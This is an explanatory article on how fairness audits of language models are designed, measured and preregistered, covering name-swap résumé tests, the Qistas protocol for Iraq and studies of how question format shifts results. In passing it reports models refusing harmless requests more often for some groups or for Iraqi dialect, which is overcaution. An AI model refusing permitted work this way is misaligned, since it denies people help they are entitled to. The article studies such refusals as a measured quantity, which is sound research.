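# Pre-specified protocols and automated sampling in fairness audits of language models

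## What a fairness audit of a language model measures

A fairness audit of a language model is a planned test of whether the model treats people differently because of their group, most often their race or gender. The auditor sends the model many requests and compares the responses, without looking at the model's inner workings. Most audits use matched pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair are identical except for the cue, a detail that signals a person's group.

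An auditor might send a model a résumé for an office job under the name Emily Walsh, ask for a rating from 1 ("do not hire") to 5 ("hire"), and then send the same résumé under the name Lakisha Washington. The résumé is the item, the name is the cue, and the two ratings are the data. Such comparisons now bear on current legal disputes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

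### From employers to models

The audit design is older than language models. In what economists call a correspondence study, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Half the résumés had distinctively White names and half had distinctively Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the gap in callbacks could be attributed to the names.

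No employer in that study saw the same résumé twice, because a duplicate under a new name would have revealed the experiment. Most job ads received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one stronger and one weaker résumé were randomly assigned Black names. The groups were therefore comparable on average across thousands of résumés, but no single comparison was exact.

A comparison between two names can be exact when the subject is a model. Unless the operator has added some form of memory, the model keeps nothing from earlier requests, so the auditor can send the same résumé under both names as often as the budget allows. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that had different names but the same education, work history, age and gender, and had it reply "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

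An auditor could instead just tally how a model treats real applicants, and Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started that way. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The ratings differed somewhat by race and gender, but the tally could not show why, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications too. So the researchers turned each application into eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and gave them to eight models. Women now scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than White ones, with nothing in the applications to account for it except the cues. (Other audits have found gaps in the opposite direction, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict*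 (2026) points out.)

A matched pair measures the effect of the cue, which is narrower than the effect of the group. A name works as a cue only if the reader associates it with the group. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people in Chicago and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but which many respondents did not take to be Black. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. They also note that a system that deletes names before rating will show no gap in a name-swap audit, even though it may still react to other traces of race or gender in the text.

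### An early audit by name

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, ran one of the first large audits of this kind, on GPT-4 and other models of the time. They asked for advice involving a named person, for instance in haggling over a car or predicting an election. They used 42 prompt templates with fixed wording and a blank for the name, filled the blank with each of 40 names in turn, and sent every resulting prompt 100 times, for a total of 168,000 responses (42 × 40 × 100).

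One template asked what to offer for a bicycle. When the prompt gave no further detail, GPT-4 suggested an average of $74 for names associated with Black people and $154 for names associated with white people. When the prompt included a reference price, the average was $394 for both. The gap an audit measures therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the dollar figures are out of date, but the grid of templates, names and repeats is still the standard layout.

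### One response is a random draw

The 100 repeats were there because a model can answer the same request differently each time. It builds a response piece by piece. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next piece of text, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one piece at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how far the draw can stray from the favourite:

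probability of piece *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose that at *T* = 1 the model has a 20% chance of giving Emily's résumé a 3, a 60% chance of giving it a 4 and a 20% chance of giving it a 5. At *T* = 0.5 those probabilities are roughly 9%, 82% and 9%, and at *T* = 2 they are roughly 27%, 46% and 27%. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely score, so the résumé gets a 4 every time.

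An auditor learns very little from a single pair of ratings, such as a 4 for Emily and a 3 for Lakisha, because the next draw might reverse them. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* that ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point at the models' default temperatures. Their prompt had the model summarize the applicant before rating, so chance wording in the summary could affect the rating.

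Setting the temperature to zero, as Gao and colleagues did, changes what the audit measures. Suppose the model gives Emily a 4 with probability 55% and Lakisha a 4 with probability 45%, and a 3 otherwise. The average gap is 0.1 points. At temperature zero, Emily always gets a 4 and Lakisha always gets a 3, so the gap grows to a full point. If the probabilities are instead 90% and 60%, the average gap is 0.3 points, but it disappears at temperature zero because both women get a 4. An audit at temperature zero suits a screening tool that also runs at temperature zero, but for any other tool it may overstate or understate the gap.

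### The usual quantities

In this example, the auditor now uses ten résumés instead of one, and the employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher. The ratings are invented.

| Résumé | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Walsh | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Lakisha Washington | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |

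The *mean score gap* is one group's average score minus the other's. For example, averages of 3.8 and 3.6 give a gap of 0.2 points. For yes-or-no responses, the gap is the difference between the groups' percentages of yes answers, in percentage points.

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes with the name. Résumés 3, 7 and 8 cross the line between 3 and 4, so the rate is 3 / 10 = 30%. The flip rate ignores direction. Emily gains from two of the flips and Lakisha from one, so their interview rates differ by only ten points. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 changed its decision in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. The change favoured the White name in 953 of those pairs and the Black name in 443, so the gap in favour of White names was (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 points. None of the newer models in the audit significantly favoured White names; they showed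 either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names. When the temperature is above zero, the expected flip rate is also above zero even if names have no effect, because a model can make different decisions about two identical résumés.

The *stereotype-consistent share* is the percentage of responses that take the side a stereotype predicts, leaving out responses that take no side. Four of the ten pairs have unequal ratings and three of those favour Emily, so the share is 3 / 4 = 75%. An indifferent model would average 50%. Baldwin (2025), in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, used this kind of count on a task where a model had to give a maths award to one of two students with equal test scores. GPT-3.5 chose the student with the Black name in 1,061 of 1,596 decisions, or 66.5%. If the stereotype is that the White student is better at maths, the stereotype-consistent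 share was 33.5%.

The *refusal gap* is the difference in how often the model declines to answer requests about different groups. If it refuses 3 of 100 requests about Lakisha and 1 of 100 about Emily, the gap is 2 percentage points. Real gaps can be far larger. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while GPT-4o-mini refused under 2% for every group. Whether refusals protect or harm a group depends on the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used harmful prompts aimed at particular groups, so groups with low refusal rates, such as men, were less protected. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) looked at harmless tasks, where the refusal itself does the harm.

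Refusals can also distort the other quantities, because auditors usually compute them from the remaining answers. In the maths-award test, GPT-4 chose someone in 28% of 2,000 prompts. It chose Black names 291 times and White names 276 times, but this apparent even-handedness applies only to the cases in which it made a choice.

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by another's. With the line at 4, Lakisha gets 6 interviews in 10 and Emily gets 7, so the ratio is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. This is the measure with legal standing. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, has auditors compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8 or below is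 a warning sign.

Ratios and gaps can give quite different impressions of the same data. The 2004 callback rates of 6.45% and 9.65% differ by only 3.2 points, but their ratio is 0.67, far below the four-fifths threshold. The same gap between rates of 60% and 63.2% would give a ratio of 0.95, well above that threshold.

### Telling a difference from luck

The results from the ten résumés favour Emily on every measure so far, but ten résumés are far too few to support any conclusion. Auditors use a handful of statistical tools to state this limit precisely.

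A *significance level* is the risk of a false alarm that the auditor accepts, usually 5%. The auditor calculates the probability of a result at least as lopsided if the names made no difference (the *p*-value), and calls the result significant if the *p*-value is below the significance level. For the four unequal pairs above, coin tosses would produce a split of 3 to 1 or worse 62.5% of the time.

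A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of audits. For GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points, Gao and colleagues report an interval from 1.82 to 2.43, so zero is well outside the range of plausible values.

*Power* is the probability that an audit will detect a true difference of a given size, and auditors commonly aim for 80%. If ratings of the same applicant have a standard deviation of half a point, an audit of ten pairs would miss a true gap of 0.1 points more than nine times in ten, while an audit of 800 pairs would nearly always detect it. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the reader knows the audit's power.

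An *equivalence test* addresses that problem by testing whether the true difference lies within a margin set in advance. The margin is the largest difference that the auditor thinks would not matter. At the usual 5% level, a result passes if its 90% confidence interval fits within the margin. Baldwin reports a *p*-value of 0.557 for GPT-4's 291 to 276 split and reasonably reads it as no detectable bias, but a failure to detect bias is not evidence of equal treatment. The 90% interval for the share of Black names runs from about 47.9% to 54.8%, so the result would pass with a margin of five percentage points either side of 50% but fail with a margin of three.

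*Correction for multiple comparisons* is for audits that run many tests, as nearly all do. When there is no real difference to find, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance is usually lower for tests that share résumés, because they are not independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the twenty must be significant at the 0.25% level. Gao and colleagues applied it to their 14 models, and two of the race gaps were no longer significant.

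A less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor flags. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses it on an audit with 90 separate evaluations. With 90 tests at the 5% level and no real differences, an auditor should expect four or five false alarms. One of the paper's borderline findings concerned the neutral baseline, the version of the résumés with no group cue.

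Every such correction needs an accurate count of the tests, but a reader of the finished audit sees only the ones the auditor chose to report. One significant result from a single planned test is decent evidence. Across twenty tests, chance alone produces at least one such result about two times in three, and a reader shown only that result can't tell how many tests were run. The choice of cut-off also matters. If the employer in the example interviewed only applicants rated 5, the impact ratio would be an alarming 0.5, but with a cut-off of 3 it would be exactly 1. Gaebler and colleagues saw something similar in their real applicant pool, where Black and Hispanic applicants came out ahead of White ones at a cut-off of 5 and behind them at 4. An auditor who picks the cut-off after seeing the ratings can report either result. This is why it helps to write down the quantity, the cut-off and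 the list of tests before collecting the first response, and to preregister that plan, which puts it on a dated public record.

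## What is fixed before the test, and how it is sealed

A plan written in advance protects an audit only if it settles the choices that could change the result. Outsiders also need a way to check that the plan was written before the auditors collected the model's responses.

### The parts of a protocol

Here is how a plan for the résumé audit might read, now with 800 résumés. The entries are invented.

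| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The two names get different average ratings and different interview rates |
| Quantities estimated | Emily's mean rating minus Lakisha's, and the same difference in the share rated 4 or higher |
| Items | The 800 résumés in one named file |
| Conditions | One model version from one provider, one prompt, temperature 1 |
| Scoring rule | The rating is the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the response |
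| Invalid or refused answers | Resend once after a technical failure, never after a refusal; count a refusal as no interview; leave it out of the mean rating, together with its partner; report refusals by name |
| Tests | Two-sided sign-flip tests at the 5% level |
| Correction family | Both tests together |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five responses to every request |
| Deviation log | Date, reason and effect of every departure from the plan |

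The sign-flip test works directly on the pairs. If the names make no difference, each résumé's gap is as likely to favour Lakisha as Emily. So the auditor gives each of the 800 gaps a random sign, takes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

A one-sided test counts only evidence in one direction, say in Emily's favour, and roughly halves the *p*-value when the result goes that way. An auditor who picks the direction after seeing the ratings therefore has a 10% risk of a false alarm while reporting 5%.

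The rule for counting refusals can determine whether an audit finds a gap. Suppose the model recommends 70 of 100 résumés under Emily's name and rejects 30, while under Lakisha's name it recommends 63, rejects 27 and declines to rate 10. If the auditor counts a refusal as no interview, Lakisha's rate is seven points lower than Emily's. If the auditor drops the refusals, Lakisha's rate is 63 / 90, or 70%, the same as Emily's.

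Fixing the correction family in advance also keeps the auditor from changing the cut-off to suit the result. With two tests in the family, the Bonferroni cut-off is 2.5%, so a *p*-value of 4% is not significant. If the auditor later decides to treat the interview rate as a separate study, the cut-off returns to 5% and the same result becomes significant. A stopping rule similarly keeps the auditor from ending data collection when the results look favourable. The deviation log records unforeseen events, such as a provider withdrawing the model halfway through the audit.

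### Sealing the plan

An auditor who keeps the plan only on their own laptop can't show others that it was fixed before the test, because they could have edited the file and reset its date. The usual remedy is a public registry. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes two, the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted. Both provide forms for recording hypotheses, sampling plans, exclusions, outcome measures and statistical models, and turn the submission into a time-stamped document that the auditor can publish immediately or keep private for a time.

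An auditor can use a file hash to show that a file has not changed. A program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. The auditor can publish the hash and withhold the file, which suits test items because items that appear online may end up in a model's training data. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare the two. The hash doesn't show when it was made, so the auditor has to post it somewhere that records the date.

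Many auditors keep their plan and code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores successive snapshots and gives each one a hash. A tag is a readable label, such as "plan-v1", for one snapshot. But the snapshot's date comes from the author's own computer, and the owner of the repository can move the tag or rewrite the history.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
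| Public registry | The plan existed in this form on this date | Whether the auditor already had responses, or had filed other plans |
| Version-control tag | Which version of the plan and code the label points to now | When the author wrote it, and whether the label has moved, unless an outsider kept a copy |
| File hash | The file on show is the one that produced the hash | When the file came into being, unless the hash appeared in a dated public place |
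| Dated amendment | What changed in the plan, and when | Whether the author had seen results before making the change |

The gap in the first row is wider for model audits than for most science. A clinical trial takes months and leaves evidence in its patients and paperwork, but an auditor can query a model in an afternoon, study the answers and register a "plan" that evening. Carro, Burnell and colleagues call this covert "post-registration" in *PREP-Eval*. They propose outside feedback as a remedy, because if a reviewer requires even a small change to the plan, responses collected earlier no longer match it. Auditors can also register a plan before anyone can query the model.

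Private registration also leaves room for selective reporting. An auditor could file twenty private plans, run them all and publish only the one that gave the desired result, which is the same problem as running twenty tests and reporting one.

### Qistas, a registered protocol for Iraq

*Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) presents a protocol meant to measure how language models treat Iraq's regional, religious and other social groups. The two researchers registered it with OSF on 29 October 2026. They know of no earlier case in which the creators of a fairness benchmark (a reusable set of test items) for language models published their hypotheses and correction families before running any model.

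The protocol never asks whether a model's answer on a contested matter is true. It compares the treatment of two matched requests, using four types of test:

- Counterfactual pairs have the model write something, such as a description of a job applicant, with one detail swapped. Human raters are to compare the quality, depth and tone of the two texts.
- Ambiguous questions name two people and leave out the deciding fact. In one illustration, a student from Karbala and a student from Dhi Qar applied for a scholarship, and one file arrived late. Whose was it? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A twin of the question adds the missing fact, for instance that a receipt log shows the Dhi Qar student applied on time.
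- Refusal pairs are two harmless requests about different groups, and all that counts is whether the model answers.
- Framing items ask for a short description of a documented event. Two human coders then check which terms the model used from a watchlist fixed in advance.

Each type covers one or more of three domains: social and regional, religious, and historical-political. Together with a comparison of standard Arabic and Iraqi dialect, this makes a grid of 15 cells. The researchers excluded four of them in advance and gave their reasons. To test for religious stereotypes, they would have had to write down a sectarian stereotype and mark it as the expected error, which would reproduce the harm they wanted to detect. They excluded historical-political stereotypes for the same reason. They also excluded religious framing items because they found no religious event whose terminology is disputed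 but whose substance is not. Finally, they excluded refusal pairs about political history because the two requests would differ in their political framing, which could be a legitimate reason to treat them differently. Because the researchers made these decisions before the test, they could not have left sectarian stereotypes out of Qistas in response to the results.

Four hypotheses are on the record, each to be tested separately for every model:

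1. The model refuses a request in Iraqi dialect more often than the same request in standard Arabic.
2. The model refuses requests about one group more often than matching requests about another, on at least one social axis, such as region.
3. That difference between groups is larger in dialect than in standard Arabic.
4. When the model picks a person in an ambiguous question, it picks the one the stereotype predicts more than half the time.

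The researchers had grounds for a one-sided test of the dialect hypothesis because, in an earlier benchmark of theirs, a family of models had refused harmless questions about Iraqi dialect, treating them as policy violations.

The test for refusals is McNemar's exact test, which ignores every pair in which the model treats both requests alike. Suppose a model refuses only the dialect version in ten pairs and only the standard version in two. Twelve fair coin tosses would give ten or more heads 1.9% of the time, so the one-sided *p*-value is 1.9%. Holm's procedure then corrects for the number of models. With twelve models, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05 / 12, or 0.42%, the next smallest below 0.05 / 11, and so on until one fails. The *p*-value of 1.9% would fail if it were the smallest of the twelve.

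The model receives each item three times. An item counts as a refusal if at least two of the three responses are refusals. For ambiguous questions, the most common choice counts, and ties are recorded as "cannot be determined". If the provider's own filter blocks a request every time, that also counts as a refusal, and the request is not resent. The whole test then runs a second time from the start. A hypothesis counts as supported only if the corrected statistical test rejects "no difference" in both runs. A rejection in only one run is reported as "not replicated".

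Requiring two rejections makes a fluke from random sampling much less likely. It does not protect against a badly written item, because both runs use the same items. It also reduces power. If one run has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, two independent runs have a 64% chance of both detecting it.

The researchers also registered what they will not test: differences within a single domain, comparisons between two named models, and the quality of the texts in counterfactual pairs. They postponed the test of text quality because nobody has yet written the scoring rule or recruited independent raters, and they declined to register a hypothesis "whose instrument is unwritten". They will file the rule as a dated amendment before any scoring begins. Both researchers belong to the team building Iraq's first large language model, which might one day be evaluated with this test, and they present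 the registration partly as a safeguard against their own interest.

The paper reports no model evaluations. The hypotheses and the analysis are sealed, but the questions are not yet. When the paper came out, the item bank had grown to 201 items, still short of the planned size, and the researchers had not frozen it. A dated addendum with the bank's hash and the list of models is due before the first run.

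### What the item review found

The paper reports a trial of the review process. Alseelawi used a checklist for each test type to review an initial bank of 58 items, built from 25 groups of templates. He accepted one group and marked the other 24 for correction, with 36 failed checks in all. Aljumaily, who had not seen his verdicts, accepted four groups, marked 20 for correction and rejected one.

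Three prompts revealed the criterion by asking for the behaviour the test was meant to observe. They told the model to write "with the same depth and style", to use "balanced descriptive terms" or to present "both sides". Five templates were supposed to have a version in Iraqi dialect, but the dialect text was a placeholder in brackets, so the true coverage was zero rather than the 20% implied by the item counts. In four groups, the two "alternative phrasings" of a question were identical. All three refusal pairs had the same theme, an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes. One swap changed a single word where Arabic grammar requires the verb and pronouns to change as well, so one version was ungrammatical.

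A failure rate of 24 in 25 overstates the problem somewhat, because the researchers wrote these items before finishing their writing guide. In the next batch, two of 20 groups needed rewording, and in the one after that, six of 17 did. But none of the faults is specific to Iraq, and software could not have found all of them. The two reviewers agreed perfectly on structural faults such as placeholders, but much less on judgements such as whether a sentence sounded natural.

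Aljumaily thought that naming two groups in an ambiguous question already hints that group matters, and the pair left that disagreement unresolved. Two templates in a later batch failed because the direction of the stereotype was unclear. One of them asked about traffic violations by men and women. Women are stereotyped both as less skilled drivers and as less reckless ones, so neither answer was clearly the stereotyped one. A team that settles such points after seeing the answers can get almost any result it wants.

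### A test against the wrong null

Even with flawless items, a test can give a false result if it compares the answers with the wrong null, the result to expect if there is no bias. Alseelawi and Aljumaily work through an example with ambiguous questions that have three options: one person, the other person, or "cannot be determined". The wrong null here for how often a model picks the stereotyped person is 1/3, the rate for a model that chooses at random.

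A model that never abstains and in effect chooses between the two people by coin toss has no stereotype bias. It would still pick the stereotyped person in about 30 of 60 questions, where the null rate of 1/3 predicts 20. Under that null, the probability of 30 or more is only 0.6%, so the model looks clearly biased. The researchers calculate that a test of this kind with 60 questions has 82% power to detect a true rate of 1/2, which means it would wrongly flag the coin-tossing model as biased about four times in five.

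The protocol leaves out abstentions and compares the stereotyped share of the remaining answers with 1/2. Of 60 such answers, an unbiased model should give 30 stereotyped ones. A model that answers by coin toss is at fault for guessing when it should abstain, and the protocol reports that separately. If a model answers fewer than 80% of the twin questions correctly, the protocol treats its result as uninterpretable.

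Testing against a null of 1/3 can also err in the other direction. Suppose a more cautious model abstains on 45 of the 60 questions and picks the stereotyped person in 12 of the other 15. Its overall rate is 12/60, or 20%, well below 1/3. But when it chose someone, it picked the stereotyped person 80% of the time, and coin tosses would give 12 or more out of 15 only 1.8% of the time. Testing only the answers in which the model chose someone is better, although each abstention leaves less data.

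### General guidance

Qistas is specific to fairness. Several broader documents set out what any AI evaluator should decide in advance, but they differ on how binding those decisions should be.

PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, has six phases, three of which come before data collection. Evaluators first state the purpose, the success criteria and the resources available. Next, they choose and justify their methods, including how they will analyse the data. Then they write a project plan and register it, publicly or privately. The remaining phases are data collection, analysis and conclusions. In the last step, evaluators explain every deviation from the plan and file the final report alongside it.

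This protocol is looser than Qistas. Pilot tests come after registration and may change the protocol. Evaluators begin the analysis phase by looking through the data, and may then adjust the analysis plan. They must document such changes, but in a fairness audit they could move a cut-off from 4 to 5 at this stage. There is little evidence so far on whether the protocol improves evaluations, because its creators illustrated it with five existing studies fitted to the template and one invented study.

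The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The guidance still appears to be a draft. In early December 2026, the news page of the NIST centre responsible for it showed no final version, but this is weak evidence because the page did not list the January draft either.

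The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers objectives and choice of benchmark, then implementation, then analysis and reporting. Evaluators decide on objectives, benchmarks and protocol design, including the number of trials per item, before the main run. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times in their own study of AI agents, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

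The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing models that recommend houses to buyers for racial steering. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organizations also signed, NFHA reports that the decisions with the highest stakes came at the start, in defining what to measure. An evaluator can follow every later step and still miss discrimination if the objectives don't include it. The signatories want objectives in high-stakes fields to cover both disparate treatment (different outputs for identical inputs across protected groups) and disparate impact (unequal outcomes). They also want a contingency plan in case the judge model becomes unavailable, a risk NFHA identified in its own test.

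*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate their work on AI testing through the network, which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators settle why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and decide on the items, prompt format, query method and scoring. It also recommends recording the model version, provider and code hash, partly because different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

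Its most useful advice for auditors is to refine prompts on separate items from those used for the final result. As a starting point, the network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a fairness audit would often need different ones. With 800 résumés, as few as 160 might be left for the evaluation. If ratings vary by half a point, as in the earlier example, an audit of that size would miss a true gap of 0.1 points more than half the time.

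The International Network's guidance calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary, which defines the term as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work with the model starts. The definition does not require a public record. The guidance also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Fairness audits fit that description, so auditors can use the advice even though it was not written for them.

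### When the law sets the metric

New York City's 2023 rule for Local Law 144 requires auditors to use the impact ratio rather than choose their own metric. For tools that score applicants, the rule also sets the cut-off at the median score of the whole sample, so a group's selection rate is the share of its members who score above that median.

A legal formula prevents an auditor from choosing the cut-off that gives the result they want, but it can suit a particular tool badly. In the earlier example with ten résumés, the median of all 20 ratings is 4, so only a 5 counts as above it. Emily has two 5s and Lakisha has one, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. But the employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, and at that cut-off the ratio is 0.86.

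The rule also leaves important choices open, including which data to use. These audits normally use records of real applicants rather than matched pairs, so a low ratio may partly reflect differences in qualifications, as in the tally of Texas teaching applicants.

### The debate over preregistration

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were debating preregistration well before Qistas. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for it in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux responded with a dialogue, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023). They raise several concerns, including that registration could favour confirming hypotheses over exploring, make researchers more cautious, and encourage them to stake claims to ideas they have not yet tested.

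The standard reply to the worry that registration limits exploration is that a registered plan forbids nothing. Carro and colleagues stress that researchers may still depart from the plan or follow up a surprise, as long as readers can tell which results were planned. This answers the worry in principle, but in practice it depends on editors and regulators taking exploratory findings seriously. That matters because an unexpected pattern of refusals may well be an audit's most important finding.

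Hofman and colleagues argue that researchers still have plenty of room for choice when they test their systems on data kept apart from the training data, a practice sometimes held up as machine learning's own safeguard. They cite an attempt to predict how often people would share a social media post. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten shares were almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts do, but predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

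The case for preregistration is even stronger for fairness audits, because an audit that swaps names estimates the effect of a cause, and that effect is often small. Hofman and colleagues distinguish this kind of work from predicting an outcome. Preregistration developed in research that estimates causal effects, where small effects, noisy measurements and significance tests produced many findings that did not replicate.

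Direct evidence that registration helps is weaker. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers use a registration template in a practice exercise and then interviewed them. Hofman and colleagues judged that several participants might have produced biased estimates without the template, but they did not compare them with a group that worked without one. They also accept that registration discourages after-the-fact decisions but does not eliminate them.

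Sealing a protocol also preserves its mistakes. If Alseelawi and Aljumaily had registered the null of 1/3, that error would have stayed in the registered protocol. A dated amendment before the first run could have fixed it without loss of credibility. An amendment after the run would still have been right, but readers would have had to trust that the results had not prompted it.

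## How the wording and format of the questions change the result

A plan seals the form of the questions along with everything else, and a different form might have produced a different verdict. Published audits give some reason to think so. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, compared eight earlier audits of language models by the task they set, the number of people in each request and the direction of the bias they found. The comparison comes to this:

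| Task | People per request | Audits favouring women or minorities | Audits favouring men or White people | Audits with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no decision | One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating | Several | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | One and several | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even the audits that tested only GPT-3.5 came to different conclusions, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The audits also differed in how they signaled race and gender and in how much other information they gave the model. Most used names, but one also stated race and gender explicitly. Gaebler and colleagues supplied whole job applications, while *What's in a Name?* used short requests for advice.

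One of the eight studies, by Nghiem and colleagues (2024), found bias both for and against women. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B chose candidates with women's names more often when selecting from several job candidates, but offered them lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time. The task and the number of candidates changed together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

### Rating alone and ranking side by side

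Lukk built FairFund-Bench to separate such choices. It consists of requests for money to cover medical care, rent or education, modelled on GoFundMe crowdfunding appeals. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand and combined them with names signalling four races and two genders, making 600 in total. In one version of a rent appeal, the writer lost a job because sales were weak, and in another because they missed shifts while drinking.

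Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, and divided $10,000 among several. Some of the sets were transparent, with the same story under every name. Others were disguised, with a different story under each name. In a single disguised set nobody can tell the effect of the name from the effect of the story, so the design has to balance the two across requests. This scheme does it for four groups and four stories, A to D:

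| | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| Request 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| Request 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| Request 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Over the four requests, each group is paired with each story once and appears in each position once. An advantage for story A or for the top of the list therefore adds the same amount to every group's average.

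When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below White claimants. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions below, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. The sign clearly reversed for only one group, and the effects were small in both formats. The claimants' stories had a far larger effect, as those whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those whose trouble followed from their own choice.

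How the models divided money depended heavily on whether the question set was transparent or disguised. In sets that varied race, the median model gave everyone an equal share 100% of the time when the set was transparent and 2% of the time when it was disguised. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias. However, some of the increase may be an artefact, because the figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Random variation can therefore only add to them, and a model that always splits equally has none.

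The reversal also does not explain much of the earlier disagreement. Lukk compares the ranking result to the results of four audits that found penalties for minorities, but all four had shown the models one person at a time.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, published in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal extends beyond charity. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency medical cases and gave each one 40 different names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. Disguised sets followed the balanced scheme above, with four levels of quality in place of the four stories. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and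 Kimi K3.

Before collecting data, the researchers chose their primary test, which was whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring reverses between rating and ranking. They found no sign of a reversal. The difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. They had also planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and women), and none was significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

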